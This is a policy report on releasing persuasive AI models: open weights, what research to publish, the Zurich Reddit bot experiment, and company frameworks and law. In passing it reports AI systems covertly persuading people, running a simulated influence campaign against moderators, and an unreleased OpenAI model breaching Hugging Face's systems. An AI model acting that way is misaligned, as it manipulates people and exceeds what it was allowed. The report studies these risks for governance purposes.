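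For fraud, averages are even less informative. Suppose a million people get a scam message, 20,000 reply, and a better model raises the share of those repliers who pay from 1.0% to 1.5%. The release would add 100 victims. If each lost £2,000, they would lose £200,000 in total, and some might lose everything. An opinion survey of the million would not detect this harm. A laboratory therefore needs a separate estimate for each kind of misuse, and the one for fraud should count victims and losses.

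### What people gain from openness

The first gain from releasing weights is to research. Kapoor and colleagues point out that several kinds of research on safety and on how models work internally need the weights. Published weights also make experiments on persuasion easier to repeat, because they stay the same while hosts regularly retire or update their models. Some research needs a model that doesn't refuse. For example, researchers have used models without safety filters to simulate online behavior, including abuse. Even with the weights, though, researchers may need an agent's training conversations to find out where it learned a tactic such as using guilt.

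People can also use published models to defend themselves. An app that warned a user that a new online friend was following a scammer's script would have to read the user's private messages, and many people would accept that only if the messages never left their phone. Tse and colleagues argue that open models let defenders respond faster and depend less on a few suppliers, but that this reduces overall risk only if defences spread faster than misuse. Defenders also may not need the most persuasive model, because a program can recognise a scam without being good at running one.

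Private use matters especially in negotiation. Suppose a tenant tells a hosted assistant the highest rent she would pay and that she has nowhere else to go. Her landlord might be a customer of the same company. The company may have strict rules against sharing what she said, but she can't check whether it follows them. If she runs the model on her own machine, she doesn't have to trust the company. Published weights also let people adapt a model to languages that its developer neglects, as Tse and colleagues note.

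Persuasion is often useful, as when AI raised money for Save the Children in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Simon says that the bottlenecks he describes limit good uses as well as bad ones. They probably limit good uses less, because someone who has decided to quit smoking will more readily give their attention to a health coach than to a stranger who wants their vote.

The last gain is political, because if only a few companies have the most persuasive systems, those companies decide which causes can use them. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, observe that a few big firms now control much of AI and want to make money from users' attention through advertising. They also think these firms will need customers' trust to keep selling subscriptions, which gives the firms a reason to behave well. But lapses can still happen, as in May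 2025, when the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball.

The field experiment weakens this argument for openness, because eight weeks of covert persuasion by the host had little effect. It also supports the argument, because the host still did better than a stranger probably would. In the worked estimate, a stranger with the 9-point model would move the people contacted by an average of 0.02 × 9, or 0.18 points, before any fading. The covert chatbot moved its users by about 1 point. The comparison is very rough, and the chatbot's true effect may have been close to zero, but it illustrates the advantage of an existing audience. A company with millions of daily users has that advantage whether or not anyone publishes weights.

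Openness can't remove this advantage entirely. Most people will keep using whichever assistant is convenient, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much about the concentrated market for computing hardware. But a charity that a host has banned, or a party whose views the host dislikes, can run an open model itself.

### Which gains need published weights

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) evaluate other ways to pursue the aims of open release. Tse and colleagues think staged release, access for vetted researchers and downloads for approved users would preserve many of the benefits. How much these options would preserve depends on the benefit in question.

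| Gain | What hosted or gated access could supply | What only published weights add |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring persuasion | Nearly everything, if the host keeps old versions available and permits the tests | Tests that the host can't forbid or end |
| Studying how the model works | Most of it, if approved researchers get the weights | Work by people the developer would reject or never hear of |
| Defence | Tools for banks, platforms and security firms | Tools that anyone can build and run on a phone |
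| Private use | Local copies for approved clinics and companies | Local copies for everyone else |
| Useful persuasion | Most charity, health and education projects | Projects and languages that the host ignores or forbids |
| Less concentrated power | A little, if an independent body decides who gets access | Freedom to use and change the model without permission |

Research on persuasion doesn't always need published weights. Velez and colleagues ran their field experiment with both DeepSeek V3.2, which anyone can download, and Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic hosts. They also note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it by sending the same questions repeatedly and checking whether the answers become more political. Anyone with an account can run this check without the weights.

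Under gated access, a developer that approves researchers can turn down its harshest critics or take six months to answer them. Kapoor and colleagues stress that broad scrutiny of earlier technologies revealed problems that the developers had missed, especially when it came from the groups those problems affected. An independent panel could handle applications more fairly, but it would still favour people with a university affiliation and time to fill in forms. Gating also removes much of the benefit of openness for private use and for spreading power more widely, because the people who gain most in these ways are those who can use a system without asking permission.

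The gains from a release should be measured against the same baseline as the harms. If a good downloadable model already exists, tenants can already get private advice and researchers can already study a persuasive system, so another release adds less benefit as well as less harm. A laboratory can't fairly credit its release with every benefit of open models while counting only the extra harm against it. It is also a mistake to blame the release for every possible scam while crediting it only with small improvements.

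The case for publishing is weakest for a system that a laboratory has trained specifically to persuade. An open general model of similar ability would already provide most of the gains in privacy, competition and research into how models work. The extra training mainly helps people who want to change someone else's mind, and many of the honest ones, such as charities and health services, could manage with hosted access. The case is stronger for a general model that also argues well. Withholding it would deprive people of many uses unrelated to persuasion, and if tests of its altered versions show little advantage over models already available, doing so would prevent little harm.

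## Deciding which research details to publish

A laboratory that withholds a persuasive system's weights still has to decide how much to publish about how it made and tested the system. A detailed paper could help banks, election officials and other researchers prepare, but it could also save scammers months of work. Biologists faced a more dangerous version of this choice in 2011, and later proposals for AI drew on their experience.

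### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects but rarely spreads between them. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. This was dual-use research, meaning that the results could be used to help or to harm. Health officials could watch for the mutations in wild birds, but someone else could try to build the virus.

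The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies, and its advisers on such research, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), reviewed the papers. The board's 22 voting members and some two dozen others spent five and a half weeks on them, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. In December the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone recreate the viruses. The advice wasn't binding, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, but NIH agreed and both journals held the papers back.

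The board changed its mind three months later. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper after some clarifications. After seeing new data, the majority concluded that the mutations didn't seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the details could help with surveillance, and that withholding them could damage cooperation with countries where the virus was circulating. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research, and that surveillance was too weak to benefit soon. The government accepted the majority's advice in April, and both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

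Redaction would have required a system for giving the missing details to people who needed them. The journals had agreed in principle to redact only if the government created that system, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. In March 2012 the board was still asking for one. It also wanted reviewers to look for dual-use problems early in a project, when researchers can still change the experiment, not when a paper is ready to print.

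### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a finding gives more help to people who want to misuse it or to people trying to stop them. They wrote the paper after OpenAI had delayed releasing the largest version of GPT-2. Both OpenAI and its critics had borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually warn the maker and then publish it.

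Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a paper helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use it but not to make the discovery themselves. It helps defenders if a remedy exists and they can get it to everyone at risk. This is easier with software than with locks, because a programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to millions of machines. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time.

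AI misuse often exploits habits that people can't easily give up. In one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. People would lose a great deal if they stopped relying on voices to recognise each other. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it. Their argument isn't a complete case for secrecy, because it leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny.

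Persuasion seems to fit this argument, because no update can make people immune to flattery. But others can warn them. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a warning that quoted the chatbot's secret instructions halved the chatbot's effect, but an AI label made practically no difference. A general warning that AI can be persuasive is probably more like the label. People also can't rely on spotting falsehoods themselves, since most listeners in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't. General warnings can also do harm, because people who become suspicious of everyone may stop believing honest sources.

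Publishing a detector can also help people evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe cite Grover, a model that wrote fake news and could also recognise it. When its developers used the detector to discard the articles it caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. Anyone with a copy of a manipulation detector could likewise rewrite a message until it passed. A laboratory can reduce this problem by giving the detector to banks and messaging platforms without publishing it.

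How much attackers gain depends on what the laboratory publishes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence. Most campaigners would have tried that anyway, so the finding helps few people who would misuse it. Attackers would find it much harder to get thousands of conversations labelled with how much each one changed someone's mind. Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism therefore seems more justified for data and trained models than for general findings.

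They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what rule the whole field ought to follow, to guard against many small increases in risk adding up.

### Where biology is a poor guide

The flu papers contained a short list of mutations that an editor could have deleted while keeping the main finding. Persuasion studies seldom contain details that can be separated this way, because anyone who learns that evidence persuades people also learns how to persuade them. The useful details are usually in files that accompany the paper, so a laboratory can often publish the whole paper and withhold those files.

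Misusing the flu papers would also have taken a laboratory, live virus and considerable skill, whereas someone can paste a persuasive prompt into a chatbot within a minute of reading it. That ease of misuse is a reason for more caution about persuasion research. But each misuse would do less harm, because a persuader has to find and hold the attention of each new listener, while an engineered virus could spread from person to person without further help and kill millions. Most persuasion results therefore call for less caution than a pandemic virus does.

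In the flu case, the "people who need to know" were a fairly small group of surveillance specialists, but almost anyone might need to recognise a manipulative chatbot. The flu case also had a single funder and two journals that were willing to wait, while an AI laboratory can post a paper on its own website the day it is finished.

### Publication norms in AI

*Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations, the fullest set of proposals for the field. Partnership on AI, which published it, is a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and other groups.

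| For whom | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Report the motive for the work, its likely consequences and the computing power used |
| Researchers | Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research |
| Research leaders | Review possible harms early in a project |
| Research leaders | Praise people who point out harms |
| Conferences and journals | Have peer reviewers judge how seriously authors considered the consequences |
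| Conferences and journals | Have a separate group decide what to do about risky papers |

Partnership on AI wants peer reviewers to reward a thorough discussion of risks, while a group with broader expertise independently judges the danger. If reviewers rejected papers because of the risks that authors listed, authors would list fewer risks. The separate group could ask for redactions, a staged release or code access limited to approved people. A laboratory can copy this arrangement by letting someone outside the research team decide what to publish.

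Even good reporting can help attackers. If a paper states how much computing power was used, other scientists can work out what they would need to repeat the work, but criminals can also estimate what it would cost. A list of possible misuses can also give people ideas for misuse, so the Partnership on AI suggests removing parts of it before publication if necessary.

Conferences have adopted the lighter proposals more readily. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required a statement of broader impacts in 2020 and introduced a checklist in 2021. Its 2025 checklist also asked authors whether they had described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Many persuasion papers now include an ethics statement, but these can be much more thorough about protecting participants than about how readers might misuse the work. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), chatbots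 had incentives that the researchers hid from participants. Its ethics statement describes the approval, the limits on harmful topics and the full explanation given afterwards, but its discussion of misuse is little more than a statement that the work is meant to be protective.

Laboratories mostly publish their findings and describe their methods, but withhold the most dangerous models. OpenAI did this with the copies of gpt-oss that it retrained for misuse, but it also withheld its thresholds for a dangerous result, although publishing them would hardly have helped an attacker. Partnership on AI warns that outsiders find it hard to tell safety concerns from commercial secrecy. A laboratory can make this easier by giving its reason for each item it withholds.

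### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known dispute about publishing AI persuasion research began over how the researchers had treated people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team linked to the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum. Users there award a "delta" to comments that change their minds, so the team could measure success by counting deltas.

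The team's draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system. One received only the user's post. Another also received the user's likely age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. For the third, the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on comments that had won deltas. The system wrote 16 possible replies to each post, and another model compared them in pairs until one was left. An account then posted that reply after a delay, usually around 15 minutes, to look natural.

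| Version | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Post and personal profile | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The comparison with human users is weaker than it looks. The team randomly assigned posts to the three versions, but not to AI or human replies, and it skipped posts that needed recent knowledge. It also left out posts that users later deleted, which reduced the sample from 1,061 posts to 478. The comparison between versions is more reliable, and it showed that profiling people, one of the most intrusive parts of the experiment, made no clear difference.

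The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI, and its moderators learned of the experiment only in March 2025, when the team wrote to them. In a public complaint, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), the moderators objected to the lack of consent, the profiling and the false identities. The team said it had checked every comment for harm and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission and pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions without experimenting on anyone.

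Oversight at the university had been weak. Its ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The university says the lead researcher left before starting the experiment and that the researchers are responsible for it. The moderators said the team had switched from arguments based on people's values to personalised ones without asking the committee again.

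The moderators wanted the results kept unpublished so that other researchers would have less reason to run similar studies. The university at first called this disproportionate, saying the study had produced important insights at little risk. Reddit's chief lawyer then announced formal legal demands. The university soon told reporters that the results would not be published. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes it as saying that the researchers had decided this of "their own accord". The researchers also apologised.

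The decision not to publish the experiment with AI-generated Reddit posts may have deterred other researchers, but it did little to keep the method secret. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) links to a saved copy of the draft, which includes a diagram of the whole system. People still cite the draft's figures, though the study never went through peer review.

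Reddit later let the moderators release the bots' comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them. The bot claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43% of these comments and appealed to outside sources, such as studies or laws, in 75%. But the archive doesn't show which version of the system wrote each comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed couldn't check whether profiling had changed the bots' tactics. Readers also can't connect the comments to the unreviewed draft that was made public.

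Other researchers have since studied covert persuasion with consent. Velez and colleagues told participants in advance that they might encounter persuasive information, but not on what topic, and set up instant alerts for unsafe conversations. They used their own chatbot service, so they didn't intrude on an existing community. Their experiment can't show how people on a forum respond to a bot they take for a person, which is the main thing the Zurich design could add. A laboratory that wants to know this could ask a forum's moderators for permission first.

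### Item by item

A laboratory can publish some parts of a persuasion study and withhold others.

| Item | Reason to publish | Reason to withhold | What recent teams did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results | Others can check them and prepare | They show persuaders what works | Hackenburg and colleagues published theirs, and the Zurich team withdrew its draft |
| Prompts | Others can repeat the test | Anyone can use them at once | Hackenburg and colleagues named the strategy they used |
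| Conversation logs | They reveal lies and tactics that averages hide | They contain private details and examples to copy | Hackenburg and colleagues published examples |
| Persuasion datasets | Others can find errors in the analysis | They can train a better persuader | The *Levers* team kept its training conversations private |
| Reward models | Others can study what they favour | They improve a persuader immediately | The *Levers* team trained its main one on OpenAI's service |
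| Training code | Others can check the method | It saves attackers work | The *Levers* team published its code |

A laboratory should nearly always publish its results, including failures. A finding that AI raises more money than professional canvassers will interest swindlers as well as charities, but swindlers can learn what works from how much money they make. Banks and regulators don't have that information, so they rely more on published results.

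**Prompts** are usually worth publishing too, because they are easy to reinvent and nobody can interpret a result without them. The exception is a prompt that reliably makes a hosted model ignore its safeguards. The computer security practice of telling the host privately and publishing after the problem is fixed works well here. If the prompt also works on a downloaded model, no one can fix the existing copies.

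The main concern with publishing conversation logs is often privacy. People who use a chatbot for weeks may tell it about their health or their marriage, and deleting their names may not hide who they are. Researchers should ask for permission to publish before the conversations begin. They can release the AI's side more freely, as Reddit did, if it doesn't repeat what the person said. Readers will often learn more about a system's tactics from a few complete conversations, published with the participants' permission, than from a table of averages.

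**Persuasion datasets**, which link conversations to changes of opinion, are harder to decide about. Openness helped to correct a well-known 2024 paper in *Science* on using a chatbot to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers learned of problems with their public dataset, then found that they had applied their screening rules inconsistently. They say a new analysis supports the same conclusions. Checks like this mostly require the opinion scores, group assignments and screening records. A laboratory could publish those and give the conversation text only to approved researchers, much as Meta did with the human games behind CICERO.

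Withholding the text would do little to stop a government, which could pay the £280,000 estimated earlier for similar data, or a scam centre with its own records. But a small political consultancy that knows how to fine-tune a model probably couldn't afford that data, and Shevlane and Dafoe expect this kind of attacker to gain most from publication.

**Reward models**, which make a system more persuasive by scoring its possible replies, are the closest equivalent to the flu mutations. Someone who downloads one can use it the same day without collecting any data. A platform might use it to flag unusually persuasive messages, but a clear explanation of why to take a medicine could score as highly as a fraudulent message. The defensive benefit therefore looks small, and gated access for researchers would preserve most of it. This choice didn't arise for the main reward model in *Levers* because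 OpenAI held the weights, but a laboratory that trains one from a downloadable model will have to decide whether to release it.

Publishing **training code** usually adds little risk, since standard fine-tuning software is already public. The risk is greater if the code removes the need for expensive data, for example by training a persuader against simulated people. If tests on real people show that such a method works, publishing the code would undo much of the benefit of keeping the conversations private. Laboratories should therefore decide on the code and the data together, before publishing either.

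## Checking company thresholds and the law

Once a laboratory has tested its system and decided what research to share, it has to check whether any rule, including its own, limits the release. Most large developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. The frameworks are broadly similar on biological weapons and cyberattacks but differ on persuasion, and OpenAI has changed its approach to persuasion twice.

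### OpenAI's persuasion category

In December 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Each category had four levels, and a model's level after safeguards determined what OpenAI could do with it.

| Level | How persuasive the model's output is | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|---|
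| Low | Like average human writing | Release it |
| Medium | Like convincing human writing, such as an article from a global news outlet | Release it |
| High | Like the most effective politicians, who can change a whole country | Develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests | Stop developing it |

OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion in August 2024. The persuasion category also affected at least one release. In February 2025, OpenAI released the model behind its "deep research" tool in ChatGPT but kept it out of the API while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion.

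Two months later OpenAI removed the category. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), this was part of the first revision since 2023, which also dropped the low and medium levels. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the capability to cause severe harm.
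- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could have caused it in the same way, or on the same scale, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't fit the tracked categories in its Preparedness Framework, citing the framework's definition of severe harm. That definition sets a very high threshold for a system that does harm by persuading people. An AI-run fraud that took $2,000 from each victim would need 100 million victims to do $200 billion of damage. A manipulated election could be a disaster for a country without meeting either part of the definition.

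The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards for labelling the origin of media. It said it would address the rest through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions to the company's decision to downgrade the risk of persuasion. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, objected that the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or people living under authoritarian governments. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to do this while language models were becoming more persuasive. A safety researcher who asked not to be named found the change reasonable, because persuasion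 is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon.

The old levels were hard to use because nobody has measured how far the most effective politicians move opinion on a 0 to 100 scale, so a tester couldn't have said where "high" began. But the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, would have made it hard to rule out that AI had reached that level. OpenAI removed the category before it had to decide whether a model had done so.

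The measures that replaced OpenAI's persuasion category are a bigger problem for open releases than the category's removal. A ban on campaigning and a team that investigates misuse can work on a hosted model, but they do almost nothing about a downloaded one. The 2025 framework does treat publishing weights as a reason to test a model again, and it recommends fine-tuning the test copy if the weights will be public. Both provisions apply only to the tracked categories, so OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss four months later left persuasion out.

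In May 2026, OpenAI included manipulation again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations. The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It sets three tiers of capability for each risk except manipulation, which has none. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after deployment may often work better than testing beforehand. The record of influence operations gives this some support, because no test of a model would reveal how large an audience its users already have. But monitoring doesn't work for models whose weights have been published.

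When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would also revise that framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the revision a rewrite. OpenAI decided to revise it because an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and another upcoming model seemed close to the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI didn't mention persuasion, and by early December it had not published the revised framework.

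### Google's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, announced a third version of its safety framework in September 2025 that added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Under the current wording, in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, and if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale.

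Most parts of that sentence narrow the threshold. The model has to change what people do as well as what they believe, so a shift in survey answers isn't enough. It has to do so reliably, and in settings that Google has identified as high-stakes. "Additional" means compared with a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. But Google doesn't put a number on "severe", so an outsider who learned that a model moved opinions by 13 points and donations by 21 pence couldn't tell from the framework whether it had crossed the threshold.

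Google calls the threshold exploratory, says that research on severe manipulation is at an early stage, and warns that the threshold may change substantially. Version 3.1 introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. These cover weapons of mass destruction and the risk that a model evades human control, but not manipulation. A model that made ordinary fraud much more profitable might therefore not reach any level in the framework, although Google's other safety rules would still apply.

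Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had not reached the manipulation threshold, and in February 2026 it concluded the same about Gemini 3.1 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro in their human experiments, so their results show what a model below the threshold can do.

For a model that reaches the threshold, Google recommends "Security Level 2+" to protect the weights from theft. This starts from the second of five levels devised by RAND, a research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-funded groups other than governments. The extra measures might include background checks, simulated attacks and a team that watches for threats from staff. Google doesn't recommend a higher level because it argues that manipulation does its harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself, so security that greatly slowed innovation would not be justified.

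Experiments on defences only partly support this argument, because the warnings and rebuttals that worked relied on somebody knowing exactly what the chatbot was doing. Someone being courted by a fake investor in a private chat has nobody with that knowledge to help them.

Google recommends the same security level for its biological and cyber thresholds, but for different reasons. For biological weapons, it thinks that defences are hard to build but that the people a model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it.

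The framework includes an exception to its rule about protecting weights from theft, because that rule looks incompatible with publishing them. Google can accept a lower level of security if it judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks", or if people can already get similar models with weaker protection.

Before Google releases a model that has reached a misuse threshold, its safeguards must have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and the security of the weights must be adequate. The exception for open release appears only under the second condition. The first still applies, and it is hard for an open release to meet because, as Google acknowledges, people who download a model can remove its safeguards. Google would probably have to argue that the release added little risk because equally capable models with few safeguards were already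 public, which the framework allows it to consider.

The framework uses both kinds of baseline discussed earlier. It measures the threshold against a world without generative AI, but lets reviewers compare a release with what anyone can already download. Each release in a series of small ones could therefore be acceptable even after the models had passed the threshold. Google's internal reviewers decide, and the framework doesn't explain how they should weigh the benefit of private advice to a tenant against the loss of a fraud victim's savings.

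### Anthropic, Meta and Z.AI

Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, but judged the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments. The company has since tested for a related ability. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarises an evaluation from the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had to use simulated social media tools to run a whole influence campaign, such as one to discourage people from voting, while simulated moderators and opponents tried to stop it.

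Anthropic ran this test on a version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests. The simulated platform can show whether a model keeps a campaign running despite obstacles, but not whether real voters would stay home.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for persuasion. OpenAI has acknowledged that Meta's framework partly inspired its own five criteria for what counts as a severe risk. The two best-known American publishers of open weights therefore used similar tests, and persuasion did not meet either company's test.

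Among leading Chinese developers of open models, Z.AI, which makes the GLM series, has taken the clearest position. It helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which sets red lines on persuasion and manipulation that go further than either American company's rules. But helping to write the framework doesn't commit Z.AI to following it, and the framework sets no numerical limit on persuasiveness.

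### European law

Of the main AI laws, only the EU's AI Act addresses manipulation directly. Since February 2025 it has banned anyone from supplying or using an AI system that relies on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

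The ban covers a system that has these effects even if nobody intended them. But it applies only if harm follows or is likely, so it is narrower than Akbulut and colleagues' definition of manipulation, under which bypassing someone's judgement is a harm in itself. The Cambodian dating scam would clearly break the ban if its targets were in Europe. The imagined lender that presses indebted customers late at night might break the second ban, if a court agreed that it was exploiting their economic situation and that a bad repayment plan was significant harm. A party's chatbot that argues honestly for its candidate breaks neither ban.

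These bans also apply to systems released under an open licence. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. That duty has applied since August 2026, though telling people this seems to do little to make a system less persuasive.

There is still some doubt about who is responsible. The bans apply to AI systems, and a file of weights is only part of a system. The bans plainly cover a swindler who turns downloaded weights into a fake financial adviser. A laboratory that published general-purpose weights a year earlier has a much stronger case that it is not responsible, unless it released them with instructions or tools designed for manipulation.

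The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models are more relevant to the laboratory. If training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause harm across the EU. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure it, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

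Developers of smaller general-purpose models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements if they release the models under an open licence, but the duties on systemic risk apply whatever the licence. Under the Commission's strict interpretation, a licence that forbids commercial use isn't open source, so CICERO's weights would not have qualified.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but those who sign must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code describes this as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or on people who make high-stakes decisions. It specifically mentions long conversations and influence that people don't notice.

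This requirement was in doubt while the Code was being negotiated. Goldman and Kahn reported that members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft that made testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI probably restored manipulation to its documents because of the final version, since it wrote its 2026 framework partly to serve as the summary that the Code requires. Google and Anthropic also signed the Code. Meta declined, so it has to show the Commission another way that it meets the same legal duties. A smaller laboratory that wants to follow the Code could start from METR's (2025) sample framework for an imaginary developer, which is based mainly on the Code's safety chapter.

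The Code's definition fits an election campaign or an attempt to sway a minister much better than a landlord's agent that takes an extra £50 a month from each tenant. Bargaining harms like this are left mostly to consumer and housing law.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European figure. Their developers must publish a report with each new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, so the law also covers open releases.

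Persuasion is mostly outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property losses, and it must happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
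- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Swaying an election isn't on this list, however much damage it does. Fraud could be, because the law's definition of theft includes theft by false pretences. But the model would have to commit the fraud itself, and if each victim lost $2,000, it would have to defraud more than 500,000 people in what a court would accept as a single incident. The dating scam would meet neither condition, since people ran it and it took in thousands of dollars a day.

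New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The state amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and it is unlikely to cover persuasion any more than that law does. The main difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Neither state stops a laboratory from publishing a persuasive model. Most of the American law that does apply is older and concerns the person using the model. Fraud is a crime with or without AI. A California law in force since 2019 also forbids using a bot to sell people something or influence their vote while misleading them about its artificial identity. These rules may deter a company in California, but they will do little to deter someone in Russia who runs a model on his own computers.

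### One imagined model under these rules

Suppose a laboratory with annual revenue of $200 million wants to publish a general-purpose model for anyone to download, including people in Europe and the United States. The model has 400 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The laboratory also trained it to persuade. With its refusals removed, it moves opinions 3 points further than the best model people can already download.

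The first thing to check is the amount of computation, since that determines which laws apply. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Here C is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵. That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The extra training in persuasion would hardly change the total.

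Each company framework binds only the company that wrote it, so the table shows how each would apply if that company had built the model.

| Rule | Does it cover this model's persuasion? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | Tests for biological, cyber and self-improvement risks only |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, but with no tiers | A judgement that the risk is acceptable, without the monitoring OpenAI prefers |
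| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Only if it reaches the manipulation threshold | An assessment, and two conditions to meet if it does |
| EU ban on manipulation | Only if the system manipulates people and significant harm is likely | Mainly a limit on those who build harmful systems from it |
| EU rules on systemic risk | Yes | The laboratory must assess and reduce the risk, and report serious incidents |
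| California's SB 53 | No, the model is too small | Nothing |
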